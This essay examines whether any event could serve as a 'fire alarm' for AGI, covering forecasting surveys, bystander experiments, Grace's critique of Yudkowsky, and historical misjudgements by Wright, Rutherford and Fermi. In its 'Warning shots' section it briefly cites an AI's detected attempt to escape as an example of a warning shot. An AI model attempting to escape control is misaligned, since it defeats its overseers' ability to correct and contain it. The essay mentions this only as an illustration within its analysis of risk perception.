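# Fire alarms for AGI: which events should change beliefs about how near it is

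## What a fire alarm for AGI would be

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do nearly all human intellectual work at least as well as people do. Researchers disagree about when it will arrive and what would show that it was close. A fire alarm for AGI is an event that would make it common knowledge that AGI is near enough to justify acting, so that people could act without embarrassment. Common knowledge here means that everyone knows something, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on.

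The phrase comes from "There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence", an essay published in October 2017 by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). He argued that no such alarm will come before AGI itself. To judge that claim, we need to know what counts as AGI and what it means to call it near, and neither is obvious.

### AGI, transformative AI and timelines

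Forecasters define AGI in different ways. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) define it as systems that perform most economically valuable work at or above human level across a wide range of domains. Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, has spoken of a system that can do "pretty much any cognitive task that humans can do". *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) quotes his phrase and rejects it, arguing that a standard limited to humans and to cognitive tasks is not really general.

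The related term "transformative AI" is defined by effect rather than ability. It means AI that changes the world as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. A system might qualify as AGI years before it transformed anything, if firms were slow to adopt it. Several narrower systems might also transform the economy together, even if none of them was an AGI.

The choice of definition can change a forecast by decades. In October 2023, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues collected predictions from 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues, reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. Some were asked about "high-level machine intelligence", which AI Impacts, the group behind the survey, defines as AI that can, unaided, do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Others were asked about "full automation of labor", when machines could be built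 to do any occupation better and more cheaply than people. Sarma and colleagues report that the median date was 2047 for high-level machine intelligence and 2116 for full automation of labor.

Sixty-nine years is an odd gap, because the definitions are so close. An occupation is made up of tasks, so a machine that beat workers at every task ought to beat them at every occupation. Sarma and colleagues explain the later date by arguing that full automation requires economic deployment as well as capability. Respondents may have read it that way, but the question was only about whether the machines *could be built*. An earlier survey of 352 researchers showed the same pattern, with 44 years for the task wording and 121 years for the occupation wording. Yudkowsky took this as a sign that people were giving estimates of something they could not estimate. A milder explanation for that survey is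 that respondents who got the occupation wording had first dated several single occupations, and may have given a later final date to stay consistent with those answers. On either account, the statement that "experts expect AGI in 2047" omits how much the date depends on the wording of the question.

Smaller differences in what is being forecast also shift the date. In February 2025, the median forecast on Metaculus, a site that pools many people's forecasts, was October 2027 for *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* and July 2032 for the "first general AI system". The second forecast had barely moved by March 2026, when a copy of its page kept by Longterm Wiki showed September 2032.

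The definition of AGI also affects how an observer judges a system that already exists. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines it as AI that matches or exceeds the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. The paper splits cognition into ten equally weighted abilities and adapts the tests psychologists use on people. Two older models, GPT-4 (2023) and GPT-5 (2025), scored 27% and 57%, and both scored zero on storing new long-term memories. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out that this kind of definition requires parity across the whole profile, so a single deep gap is enough to disqualify a system. An employer who buys finished work might not care about the memory gap, provided the system could keep good notes. People can therefore agree on all of a system's scores and still disagree about whether it is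 AGI.

Among people who study AI, a *timeline* is a probability distribution over the dates when AGI might arrive. People often quote only its median, the date by which the forecaster thinks AGI is as likely as not to have arrived.

Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives enough of a distribution to show what a single forecast year leaves out. The institute polls a panel of AI experts and superforecasters, generalists who have made unusually accurate predictions in tournaments. It counts a system as AGI only if it is commercially available and outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in the job, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The institute asked how likely it was that more than half the panel would agree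 before 2100 that such a system existed, and in what year if so. The median expert put the probability at 80%. Assuming it happens, the experts' median year was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065.

Those last figures are conditional, and multiplying each by 0.8 gives a rough unconditional timeline (rough because each number is itself a median over many people):

| By the end of | If AGI comes before 2100 | Unconditionally |
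|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |

So these experts' median date for AGI is later than the quoted 2050, somewhere between 2050 and 2065. They also give about a one in five chance that AGI arrives by 2039. Someone deciding whether to start a fifteen-year research programme in 2026 may care much more about that chance than about the median. An event that bears on AGI moves probability from some years to others, and it can make arrival in the next five years much more likely while barely changing the median.

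### The policy of waiting

In 2017, Yudkowsky criticized the policy of waiting to work on AGI safety until something shows that AGI is coming. Supporters of this policy seldom spelled it out, but they reasoned that AGI is far off, so nobody can yet do useful work on making it safe. Yudkowsky objected that nobody had specified what the signal would be. Without a specified signal, people following the policy can't know when to start or check whether that time has already passed.

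He borrowed an example from Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley. Suppose astronomers pick up radio signals, find a spaceship with their telescopes, and work out that aliens will land in thirty years. Nobody would dismiss the news because thirty years is a long time. Russell later told another version in his book *Human Compatible* (2019), which TIME's *Stuart Russell* retells. In it, the aliens e-mail humanity to warn that they will arrive in 30–50 years, and receive an automatic reply that humanity is out of the office.

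The example shows that distance in time is not by itself a reason to do nothing. It does not show that useful work is possible today; for that, Yudkowsky cited existing technical research agendas. He used the example to argue that anyone who says work should start later is putting the matter off unless they have a schedule of what needs doing and how many years before the aliens land each piece should begin. Someone with such a schedule might have good grounds for waiting, since some work does need tools that do not exist yet.

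The analogy is imperfect because the astronomers know the date and anyone with a telescope can check it, whereas an AGI timeline is spread over decades. One could reply to Yudkowsky that this uncertainty is a reason to wait, since a few more years may bring better information and early work may turn out to be aimed at the wrong kind of system. He gave two answers. First, he thought that people who say "later" tend to keep saying it. He had seen this with donors to his own institute, where those who planned to give "next year" were quite often still planning to a year later. He also thought that institutions that handle a problem badly now will not suddenly handle it well when a sign appears. Second, he made the claim in his title, that the information people are waiting for will not arrive in the form they need.

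### What the essay claims

Yudkowsky allowed that there may be some evidence before AGI arrives, like smoke seeping under a door, and he discussed whether AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that had beaten the world's best Go players, was an example. But he claimed that such evidence will always be open to dispute. Short of a running AGI, he said, there will be no sign that everyone recognises, and knows that others recognise, as showing AGI to be ten, five or two years away. He thought researchers' own sense of how hard the work is cannot provide that sign either, because work at the frontier feels hard at every stage.

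This is compatible with AGI being a long way off, and Yudkowsky said he was not claiming to know it was imminent. It is also compatible with public panic, which he thought might break out for bad reasons unrelated to when AGI will arrive, such as a Hollywood film.

He also made a stronger prediction, that people will probably "occupy our present epistemic state until very near the end", which MIRI quoted when it announced the essay. He expected that after each breakthrough, nobody would know how many more were needed. This could be true even of a perfect forecaster. Someone who rolls a twenty-sided die until it shows a one should expect to need twenty rolls. After a hundred failures, they should still expect to need twenty more, and the same is true just before they roll a one. Their forecast is correct throughout but gives no warning. Whether AI progress resembles the die is an open question.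 If progress leaves measurable traces that grow as AGI approaches, expected timelines should shorten along the way, and the stronger prediction would be wrong even if the claim about common knowledge is right.

That claim requires less than it may seem to, because a few prominent scientists who publicly dissent are enough to prevent common knowledge on nearly any subject. Katja Grace (2021), lead author of the survey described above, is agnostic about whether an alarm will come but doubts that it matters much. She thinks people are more likely waiting for accumulating evidence, escalating discussion and some individuals willing to risk embarrassment early, which are what usually change opinion. If she is right, waiting for clearer evidence could be less hopeless than Yudkowsky made it out to be, even if his claim is true.

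### Evidence and permission

Much of the confusion about fire alarms comes from conflating whether an event is evidence that AGI is near with whether it makes acting on that belief socially acceptable.

Yudkowsky argues that a fire alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke, but that it empties a building because nobody looks foolish for leaving. He could not recall ever leaving a building for an alarm and finding a real fire. A woman working alone late in an office who sees smoke under a door has good evidence of a fire, but she doesn't know how colleagues would regard her if she ran outside. In a 1968 experiment, people in groups often stayed in a room that was filling with smoke. When the office alarm rings the next day, as it does most months, everybody leaves, though hardly anyone believes there is a fire.

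The same can happen with AI. Suppose a dozen engineers at a laboratory, all bound to secrecy, watch an unreleased system complete, unaided, a research project that would have taken them a year. They should revise their timelines a good deal, but neither the evidence nor the social situation has changed for everyone else. In March 2023, Russell and more than 30,000 others signed an open letter calling for a pause on giant AI experiments. The letter demonstrated no new capability. At most it showed what the signatories already thought, which is weak evidence about dates. Yet Russell told TIME that recent advances and expressions of concern such as the letter had made governments receptive to the case for safety.

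Opposition to older technologies has grown after events that had little to do with their safety. AI Impacts' *Examples of Warning Signs* (2023) lists mad cow disease, which spread through cattle feed, among the events behind European opposition to genetically modified crops, but rates its relevance to those crops as low. Opposition rose by double digits in many European countries between 1996 and 1999, and supermarkets withdrew the products. Other events contributed, including the cloning of Dolly the sheep, which also had little to do with the safety of crops.

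Yudkowsky proposed a test for someone who thinks AGI has a 50% chance of arriving within some number of years but feels too uncertain to act on it. She imagines that everyone else on Earth holds the same estimate and agrees that some particular policy is the right response. If acting then feels quite different, even though the probability has not changed, her main obstacle was worry about other people's opinions, and more evidence about dates would not have removed that worry.

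### Warning shots

People often use "fire alarm" and "warning shot" for the same thing. A warning shot is a harmful incident that shows AI to be dangerous. EA Forum's *Warning shot* defines it narrowly, as a global catastrophe that reduces the risk of something worse by increasing concern. According to AISafety.info's *What is a "warning shot"?*, looser usage covers any AI-caused event that inspires concern, including an attempted escape that people detect before it does harm. A fire alarm need not harm anyone. The same site's *What is an "AGI fire alarm"?* gives the example of an AI winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, if it were widely agreed that general human-level reasoning would follow soon after. Without that agreement, the medal would not count as a fire alarm.

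An event can show that AI is dangerous without showing that AGI is near. A fairly weak system with access to a power grid could cause a disaster from which we would learn much about careless deployment but almost nothing about when AGI will arrive. A far more capable system might cause no harm and still be the best evidence yet that AGI is close.

The size of the reaction also does not depend only on the size of the harm. The partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979 did damage too small to measure, by AI Impacts' account, yet no new nuclear plant began construction in the United States for decades. The accident reinforced an existing trend, since utilities had already cancelled many planned plants and regulators had been tightening the rules. Yudkowsky and his co-author Nate Soares are less definite about whether AI will produce comparable incidents than Yudkowsky was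 about fire alarms. In *Will there be warning shots?*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they write that this is not easy to predict, but they are confident that the world is not prepared to make full use of such an event.

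## Why people wait for a signal before they react

Yudkowsky's account of fire alarms starts from an experiment that the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley published in 1968, in *Group Inhibition of Bystander Intervention in Emergencies*. The participants were reacting to smoke in a room, so whether the result applies to AGI depends on why they behaved as they did.

### The smoke-filled room

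Latané and Darley had students fill in a questionnaire, and soon afterwards let white smoke into the room through a vent. Some students were alone, and others sat with two actors told to seem unconcerned. The rest sat in groups of three, and none of them knew the smoke was staged.

Seventy-five percent of the students who were alone reported the smoke, but only 10% of those sitting with the actors did. Someone reported it in only three of the eight groups of three students, although the smoke became thick enough to make people cough. After four minutes, just one of the 24 students in these groups had reported it, while most of the lone students had already done so.

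If three people each had a 75% chance of reporting the smoke and decided independently, the chance that none would report it is 0.25 × 0.25 × 0.25, or about 1.6%. Somebody should therefore have reported it in over 98% of the groups, but somebody did in only 38%. Because there were only eight groups, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate is wide, from about 9% to 76%. It excludes 98% but just includes 75%. The experiment is therefore strong evidence that people hold back in company, and weaker evidence that three people together are less likely to react than one person alone.

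The students who stayed put all said afterwards that they had decided it wasn't a fire. Many thought it was steam or vapour from the air conditioning. Two, from different groups, guessed that it was a "truth gas" to make them answer the questionnaire honestly. Nearly all claimed to have paid little attention to the other people in the room. In her 2021 critique of Yudkowsky, Grace notes that Latané and Darley favoured the explanation that people are less likely to see something as dangerous when those around them look relaxed. They doubted that company had just made the students braver, because the students said there was no fire, rather than a fire they could put up with.

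Psychologists call this pluralistic ignorance. Each member of a group takes the others' outward calm as evidence that nothing is wrong, while the others are doing the same. Lumen Learning's textbook chapter *Group Behavior* places it at the first of several decisions a bystander has to make, which is whether there is an emergency at all. The next is whether to take responsibility, and people can fail to do so even when they recognize the emergency. In an earlier experiment by the same two psychologists, participants heard someone in another room having what sounded like an epileptic fit. They were less likely to help if they thought four other people could also hear it than if they thought they were the only one. They could not see the other listeners, so they could not misread anyone's calm, and nobody was watching who might think them foolish.

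A fire alarm deals with pluralistic ignorance much better than with diffusion of responsibility. Yudkowsky's earlier post *Bystander Apathy* named diffusion of responsibility as one of two main causes of inaction in groups, but his 2017 essay discusses only pluralistic ignorance. Even if every government knew that AGI was five years away, and knew that the others knew, each could still leave the expensive precautions to somebody else.

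It is also not obvious that the groups were making a mistake. Grace points out that a difference between groups and individuals does not show which of them is wrong, and that there was no fire. Someone who sees two people ignoring smoke may reasonably suspect that they know something about it. This is a better defence of the students who sat with actors than of the groups of three, in which nobody had any special knowledge and the others' calm was very weak evidence that the smoke was harmless.

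### Later tests

Later studies have mostly confirmed that individuals are less likely to help when others are present. In *The Bystander-Effect* (2011), Fischer, Krueger and colleagues reviewed many studies of both dangerous and harmless emergencies. The average effect is small to medium, so the drop from 75% to 10% is an extreme case.

The effect can almost disappear when an emergency is dangerous. In an experiment by Peter Fischer and three colleagues, participants saw a man becoming violent and could go to help a woman. The Psychologist reports that when the man was small and skinny, 50% of participants who were alone went to help, against 6% of those with company. When he was large and brutish, the figures were 44% and 40%. In *The unresponsive bystander* (2006), the researchers expected this because people recognise a dangerous emergency faster and more clearly, and because refusing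 to help has worse consequences.

Bystanders in real emergencies also behave rather differently from those in the laboratory. *Would I be Helped?* (Philpot, Liebst and colleagues, 2019) examined surveillance footage of 219 public conflicts in Amsterdam, Cape Town and Lancaster. At least one bystander intervened in 90.9% of them. On average, about 16 bystanders were present and fewer than four intervened, so the victim nearly always got help even though most bystanders did nothing. Each additional bystander raised the odds of someone intervening by about 10%. According to PsyPost's *Cross-national CCTV footage reveals that bystanders intervene*, the researchers acknowledge that their definition of intervening may be too broad, since it included calming touches, and that some bystanders in these nightlife districts had probably been drinking.

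A street fight is easy to recognise, whereas people who know a lot about AI disagree about what its progress means. AI is more like the smoke, so we should expect people to hold back. But the footage gives us reason to doubt that a whole society will do nothing just because most of its members are reluctant. Three students may all stay in their seats, but among many thousands of researchers and officials, a few will probably act, as Yudkowsky did.

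### From smoke to alarms

Yudkowsky combined the experiment with his view that people readily obey a fire alarm even though it is weaker evidence of fire than smoke is. A student alone usually reports the smoke, so the smoke is enough to make getting up seem worthwhile. In company, the same student usually stays, although the danger and the effort of leaving are the same. Students in company feel unsure whether there is a fire, but if that doubt were holding them back, they should hesitate even more when they hear an alarm.

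He concluded that people think they are unsure whether there is a fire, when they are really worried that others disagree with them and will think them foolish. So the alarm must work by making it socially safe to react, since everyone can hear it and knows that everyone else can too.

This could happen even when the danger is small. Grace gives the example of someone who thinks there is a 5% risk of fire but fears her friends will think she is fleeing a 0.01% risk. She might be more willing to leave if everyone knew, and knew that the others knew, that the risk was 1%. Grace doubts that this usually happens, because people have no idea what probability of fire an alarm indicates. Also, anyone who sees a companion walk out of a smoky room can probably see the smoke too.

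The inference depends on smoke being stronger evidence of fire than an alarm, which is true only for someone who has recognised it as smoke. The students who took it for steam would have learned something new from an alarm. On Latané and Darley's explanation, an alarm could therefore work by correcting a mistaken belief, without changing what anyone finds embarrassing. The experiment cannot distinguish the two explanations, because people who sincerely thought the smoke was steam and people who were hiding their fear, even from themselves, would give the same answers afterwards.

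A similar problem affects Yudkowsky's test of imagining that everyone else shares one's estimate and agrees on a policy. Universal agreement would change how well some policies work, as well as how embarrassing they are to support. A limit on the size of AI training runs works much better if every developer observes it, so a developer could sensibly support a limit in the imagined world but hesitate to adopt one alone in the real world. The test is more revealing for choices that are worthwhile whatever others do, such as a student's decision to spend a year learning about AI safety.

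### What gets people out of a building

Grace tentatively accepts that people act less cautiously when they fear looking frightened, but she disputes that alarms solve this. In a filmed rerun of the smoke experiment that added a smoke alarm, the participant who was alone jumped up to investigate, while those sitting with actors stayed where they were. In another filmed experiment, people who heard a fire alarm waited for instructions, many growing increasingly nervous, but moved quickly once a fire warden told them to leave. She also cites a 1979 fire at a Woolworths store in Manchester that killed ten people, all in the restaurant. Some diners reportedly wanted to finish the meals they had paid for, even though they could see the smoke and hear the alarms.

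This evidence is mostly anecdotal. The researchers never wrote up the rerun, and Grace is not sure that reluctance to leave explains the Woolworths deaths. But even occasional failures are a problem for a theory based on common knowledge. If I know that people sometimes ignore alarms, I can't be certain that everyone around me thinks leaving is reasonable, let alone that they all know this about one another. Yudkowsky could make the weaker claim that an alarm makes embarrassment less likely. That would be enough to get many people outside, but lesser events could have the same effect to a smaller degree.

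She guesses that alarms mostly help people who have no other evidence of a fire because they are asleep or in another part of the building. When she searched for stories of people saved by alarms, she found only cases like these. But she admits that people are less likely to tell stories about sitting in smoke, too embarrassed to leave until an alarm sounded.

Alarms also provide evidence that does not depend on anyone's personal judgement. Someone who gets up because an alarm is ringing does not have to defend her sense of smell, as she would if she got up because she smelled smoke. Grace thought in 2021 that there was already plenty of evidence of this kind about AI, including her own survey, in which the median machine learning researcher put the chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, at about 5%. A worried person can cite that figure without claiming any special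 insight, even if most people have never heard of it.

When a fire alarm rings in a school or university hall, students may leave more because someone will be angry if they stay than because they see evidence of a fire. The official who wrote the rule did so long before any fire and from a safe distance, so nobody could accuse him of panicking. A prior commitment works in much the same way. Someone who has announced that she will go outside if the alarm rings can do so while revealing little about how frightened she is. An AI company could similarly decide in advance which test result would make it stop training a model.

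Grace also questions whether fear is what people are hiding. She thinks it would feel similarly hard to get up from the questionnaire if hundred-dollar bills were falling outside the window. Perhaps people dislike doing anything the rest of the group isn't doing, or perhaps walking out is an implicit request for others to follow, and it hurts when nobody does. One test would be to have someone announce, "I'm just going outside because I'm unreasonably cautious." This should make leaving harder if people are ashamed of fear, and easier if they worry about seeming to lead the group. Grace suspects it would be easier, though she is relying on introspection.

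The difference matters for AI because people mind standing out less once there is a group to join. When one person leaves a smoky room, leaving becomes less embarrassing for the next. Eventually the people who have left may form a group whose approval others want, and some people will then be embarrassed *not* to be afraid. Grace thinks something like this happened with climate change and Covid, where people on each side cared mainly about what their own side thought.

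### Action without an alarm

She argues from history that people have often acted on risks without any single event that prompted them. In 1976 the United States National Academy of Sciences concluded that there was strong scientific support for the theory that chemicals called CFCs were depleting the ozone layer, and several countries banned them. The Academy's conclusion was perhaps the nearest thing to an alarm in that case, but it came about because a smaller number of people were already worried and had started investigating. Concern about recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms, also began with a few scientists who were uneasy about particular experiments. It grew until researchers met at Asilomar in California to discuss precautions, which other scientists opposed until the end.

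Even an unmistakable event doesn't guarantee that people will agree on a response. The bombing of Hiroshima gave the whole world an obvious moment to take nuclear weapons seriously, yet Japan had not surrendered three days later, when the United States bombed Nagasaki. Grace is unsure whether surrendering can fairly be compared to leaving a burning building.

These are brief sketches, and Grace says her account of ozone comes from a quick look at Wikipedia. They also mostly cover risks that ended up getting a lot of attention, so they can't show how often people ignored an ambiguous warning. They do show that people can act without common knowledge, though action on AGI might still come too late. Governments had time to ban CFCs after the evidence came in, but nobody knows how much time there will be between convincing evidence of AGI and AGI itself.

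One reader replied to Grace that the problem is that natural alarms are rare. Creating common knowledge takes resources, so it tends not to happen unless someone has invested in a way to do it. On this view, Covid, the Chernobyl accident and the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger* show what happens when no one has done this.

Grace's examples do not refute Yudkowsky, who never claimed that other risks came with alarms. The disasters also don't show that a lack of common knowledge was to blame. Before the *Challenger* launch, engineers at the company that made the booster rockets argued against launching in the cold, and their managers overruled them. A rule that let the engineers stop the launch would probably have helped more than an alarm.

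Grace is almost as pessimistic as Yudkowsky about the outcome. She says she is more worried about AI than most people, and suspects that coordinated action will come too late. They disagree mainly about what an individual should do in the meantime. Yudkowsky says to act now, because the signal people are waiting for won't come. Grace says to keep reading the evidence and correct for the pressure to seem relaxed. She has the better argument on this point, because the lack of a future alarm is not evidence that AGI is near. Someone who has honestly corrected for social pressure and still thinks AGI is far away has no reason to change that estimate just because nothing will ever settle the question.

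### Building an alarm

Fire alarms work partly because people installed them, agreed on what they mean and practised leaving when they ring. Grace suggests doing the same for AI. People would choose measurable thresholds before they had an incentive to explain them away, get respected authorities to agree on the precautions to take at each one, and publish how close AI systems were to reaching them. A company could also appoint the equivalent of a fire warden, with the power to halt projects. She thinks that when someone like Stephen Hawking says AI is a problem, the statement is more like a fire alarm than AlphaGo was, because the speaker takes responsibility for the judgement.

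Yudkowsky had anticipated proposals of this kind. He wrote that nobody had described an alarm and argued convincingly for how much time it would leave, and that if someone did, the next person would propose something completely different. This is a serious objection to any threshold meant to show how far away AGI is. It is less serious if the threshold only triggers a precaution, because people can take a precaution without knowing how near AGI is, just as a university can empty a building whenever the alarm rings without knowing the probability of a fire.

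But the university controls the building, and no one has comparable control over every AI developer. False alarms are another difficulty. Grace recalls fleeing an Oxford dormitory so many times in quick succession that by the last time she was hardly worried about fire. People might similarly stop taking an AI threshold seriously if it were crossed three times without any visible consequence.

### What each account predicts about AI

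Both accounts are compatible with prominent people disagreeing about AGI until it arrives, so continued disagreement does not favour either. They differ more on how behaviour should change before then.

| What to observe | If people need an alarm | If concern builds in steps |
|---|---|---|
| What people say in private and in public | Many are more worried in anonymous surveys than under their own names, and the gap persists | The gap shrinks as more people speak openly |
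| When institutions act | Very late, or after an event that has little to do with how near AGI is | Gradually, as evidence accumulates, with some reversals |
| What happens to those who act early | They remain isolated | They make it easier for others to follow, and opposing camps may form |

Some growth in concern would not count against Yudkowsky's view, because he allowed that it might become acceptable, shortly before the end, to say that AGI was ten or fifteen years away. It would be harder for him to explain why institutions took substantial precautions early, while experts were still arguing about the evidence. Grace's account would be hard to defend if the evidence grew much stronger for years while people kept their worries private and institutions did little.

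We can use the public response to AI events in 2026 to test both accounts, but only if we can judge the strength of the evidence separately from the reaction to it. Calm could mean that people are hiding their concern, or that they have looked at the evidence and found it weak.

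## Why researchers' sense of difficulty says little about timing

Many researchers who are calm about AGI have looked at the evidence, including their own experience of how hard it is to make AI do anything. Yudkowsky thought this experience was almost worthless for judging when AGI will arrive. In his 2017 essay, he wrote that leading scientists had already published the conditions under which they would believe AGI was imminent, and he reduced these to three. He named none of the scientists and put the conditions in his own, rather mocking words, so the list is not a survey of the field.

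### Three personal tests

The scientists, on his account, will believe AGI is near when one of these things happens:

- They can personally see how to build it with the tools they have now.
- Their own jobs stop feeling difficult.
- An AI impresses them with how smart it is, in ways that still seem magical because they don't know how to engineer them. In practice this means that it seems smart in conversation.

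Yudkowsky thought all three signs would come too late to be useful. By the time an ordinary researcher can see how to build AGI, someone better informed has probably seen it already. Work at the frontier always feels difficult, so researchers would not notice it getting easier as AGI approached. He also assumed that an AI that seemed smart in conversation would already be an AGI.

He was wrong about conversation. ChatGPT, the chatbot that OpenAI released in November 2022, seemed smart to many people who talked to it. One reader of the essay asked whether that made it an AGI or whether his perception was at fault. By most definitions it was not an AGI, and even GPT-4, the stronger model that followed a few months later, fell far short of AGI on the scale that Hendrycks and colleagues built. So a system can impress people in conversation years before AGI arrives, and it remains unclear whether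 their reaction tells us anything about the date.

### Why frontier work always feels hard

AI researchers may find their work equally frustrating whether AGI is four or forty years away, because they work on whatever is still difficult. Companies don't pay senior researchers large salaries to do what a graduate student could do in a week, so once a technique becomes routine, the researchers move on to something that isn't. They are in much the same position as a doctor who only sees patients whom other doctors have failed to diagnose, and who will find medicine hard however much it improves.

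A researcher's frustration reflects the gap between her current tools and her current project. The date of AGI depends on how fast the tools improve, which she can't judge from how hard they are to use now. Yudkowsky asked people on Twitter how many years it took before one computer science graduate could do in a week anything the whole research community had once been able to do with neural networks. The most common answer was five. He didn't know the respondents' credentials, but the figure sounded right to him. Faster chips and better software and training methods had made most of what was barely possible in 2012 fairly straightforward by 2017.

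More recent measurements show large changes within months. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often the company's agents could complete research tasks on their own. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the rate rose from 23% in March 2026 to 46% in October. OpenAI made these estimates itself, and the rate varied a lot with the kind of work.

In *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, describes a pilot it ran. Participants had eight hours to make a model-training script run faster, using either Anthropic's Opus 4.6 or its newer Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to get as far as the others did in eight. The pilot was small and covered one task, but it shows why estimates of the remaining work go out of date if they assume today's tools.

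The argument from future tools has a limit, though, because all these examples concern things that were already possible. Better tools let students do what experts could once barely do, but that doesn't mean they will make the impossible possible within five years. If AGI requires an idea that nobody has had, faster chips may not supply it. Yudkowsky's argument shows that we can't conclude AGI is decades away just because the work is painfully hard today, but it doesn't support any particular alternative estimate.

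He also suspected that many confident long forecasts were not based on any model of progress. At a conference where a panel of well-known researchers agreed that AGI was very far off, he asked them to name the least impressive thing they were very confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, two of them answered tentatively. One named a robot that could empty a dishwasher without breaking the dishes. The other named Winograd schemas, sentences in which it takes common sense to work out what a pronoun refers to. The best systems were getting 50–60% of these right, and the panellist was confident that they would not reach 80 or 90% in two years.

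That forecast seems to have held. OpenAI's GPT-2 scored about 71% in February 2019, but another system had reached 90% by the end of that year. The panellist knew the field well enough to forecast two years ahead, but the same forecast over three years would probably have failed. This is only one case, but it suggests that a researcher can have a good sense of what is coming next and still be unable to say much about the next decade.

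### The best knowledge and the average

When a technology is first built depends on what the best-informed people know. Most researchers are not among them, and Yudkowsky thought they rarely correct for this. In late 1942, Fermi's team was secretly building a graphite reactor at the University of Chicago. A physicist who hadn't heard of the project might have sincerely reported that nobody knew how to get power from uranium, but he would have been describing only his own knowledge.

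Something similar happens with AI, though the gap is smaller. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how much AI was speeding up research at the company. It reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that it could help other developers. Outsiders can therefore read METR's conclusions but can't check most of the evidence behind them.

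METR estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as before, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. This surprised even well-informed people. The blogger thezvi reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration, and that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

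But secrecy explains only part of their surprise. As thezvi points out, six weeks earlier Anthropic had published an estimate of at least 1.5 times, and people at the AI companies had been saying openly that things were moving fast. Outsiders had heard these claims and discounted them. Even the researchers with access to the redacted evidence were uncertain. METR says that much of it had several plausible interpretations and that researchers at both organisations remained very unsure about it. Access to such evidence helps, but the people who have it may still not know when AGI will arrive.

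Sarah Constantin, who was working on applications of AI and thought AGI was further away than Yudkowsky did, replied to his essay in 2017. She accepted that a secret laboratory might be far ahead of published research, but said this is always technically possible. Seeing no evidence of AGI is still weak evidence that it doesn't exist. As a rough test, she considered her reactions to new papers from the top conferences. About half the time she was surprised that something could already be done, and half the time that it hadn't been done before. She thought a large hidden lead would have produced a different pattern, unless the secretive researchers were far more strategic than people usually are.

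Constantin was right to treat the lack of evidence as evidence. Her point is stronger when the leading developers sell access to their models, because hiding a much better one for years would cost them a lot of money. But it mostly bears on whether somebody has AGI now, and tells us much less about what three more years of ordinary, public research will produce.

### Wright, Rutherford and Fermi

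To support his argument, Yudkowsky cited three famous scientists who misjudged what was coming. The stories are broadly true, but what the scientists said was less clear-cut than the usual retellings.

In a speech to the Aéro-Club de France in November 1908, Wilbur Wright confessed that in 1901 he had told his brother Orville that men would not fly for fifty years. In another account, he remembered saying that it would not happen in their lifetime. The fifty-year figure therefore depends on his memory of a private remark, recalled seven years later in a speech where he was making fun of his own predictions.

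Wright's forecast for the whole field reflected how difficult flight felt after a discouraging summer at Kitty Hawk, where the brothers' new glider produced much less lift than they had calculated from published data. That autumn they built a small wind tunnel and made their own measurements, which made the forecast obsolete. Their 1902 glider flew well, and they made their first powered flights on 17 December 1903.

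Ernest Rutherford's remark is better documented, because he made it in public. In September 1933, newspapers reported him telling a scientific meeting in Leicester that anyone who looked for a source of power in the transformation of atoms was "talking moonshine". Physicists at the time split atoms by firing particles at them, but hardly any hit a nucleus, so the experiments used far more energy than they released. Rutherford was right that this was a hopeless way to produce power.

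Rutherford's mistake was to judge the goal by the method he knew. The Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard was annoyed by a report of the speech and soon thought of a chain reaction, in which each split nucleus would release neutrons that split more nuclei. James Chadwick had discovered the neutron the year before, in Rutherford's laboratory. Fermi's team achieved a chain reaction on 2 December 1942, a little over nine years after the speech. Rutherford may have been less dismissive in private, since he reportedly advised Maurice Hankey, a senior British official, to keep an eye on the subject.

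Yudkowsky wrote that in 1939 Enrico Fermi voiced 90% confidence that a chain reaction in uranium was impossible. The figure comes from a conversation early that year that Leo Szilard later recalled. Scientists had just learned that uranium nuclei could split. Fermi called it a "remote possibility" that the splitting released neutrons, which would perhaps make a chain reaction possible. When the physicist Isidor Rabi asked what he meant by remote, Fermi said ten percent. Rabi replied that ten percent is not remote if it means we may die of it.

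Fermi's ten percent was his estimate of the chance that uranium fission releases the neutrons needed for a chain reaction, not a judgment of how hard a reactor would be to build. Within a couple of months, experiments by several teams, including his own, had detected the neutrons, and he went on to build the reactor. One surprise doesn't show that he was a bad forecaster, because events given a ten percent chance should happen one time in ten. Rabi drew the better lesson, that Fermi was treating a serious chance as negligible. Yudkowsky also recalled that Fermi said a year later that nuclear power was fifty years away, but admitted that he had not kept the source, so that claim shouldn't count as evidence.

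### How much the argument proves

These examples are famous because the technology arrived soon afterwards. Inventors who correctly said their machine was fifty years away are rarely quoted. Well-known AI researchers have also made the opposite mistake of expecting success too soon. Herbert Simon, one of the field's founders, had helped to write some of the most impressive programs of his time, but he was wrong by decades when he wrote in 1965 that within twenty years machines would be capable of doing any work a man can do.

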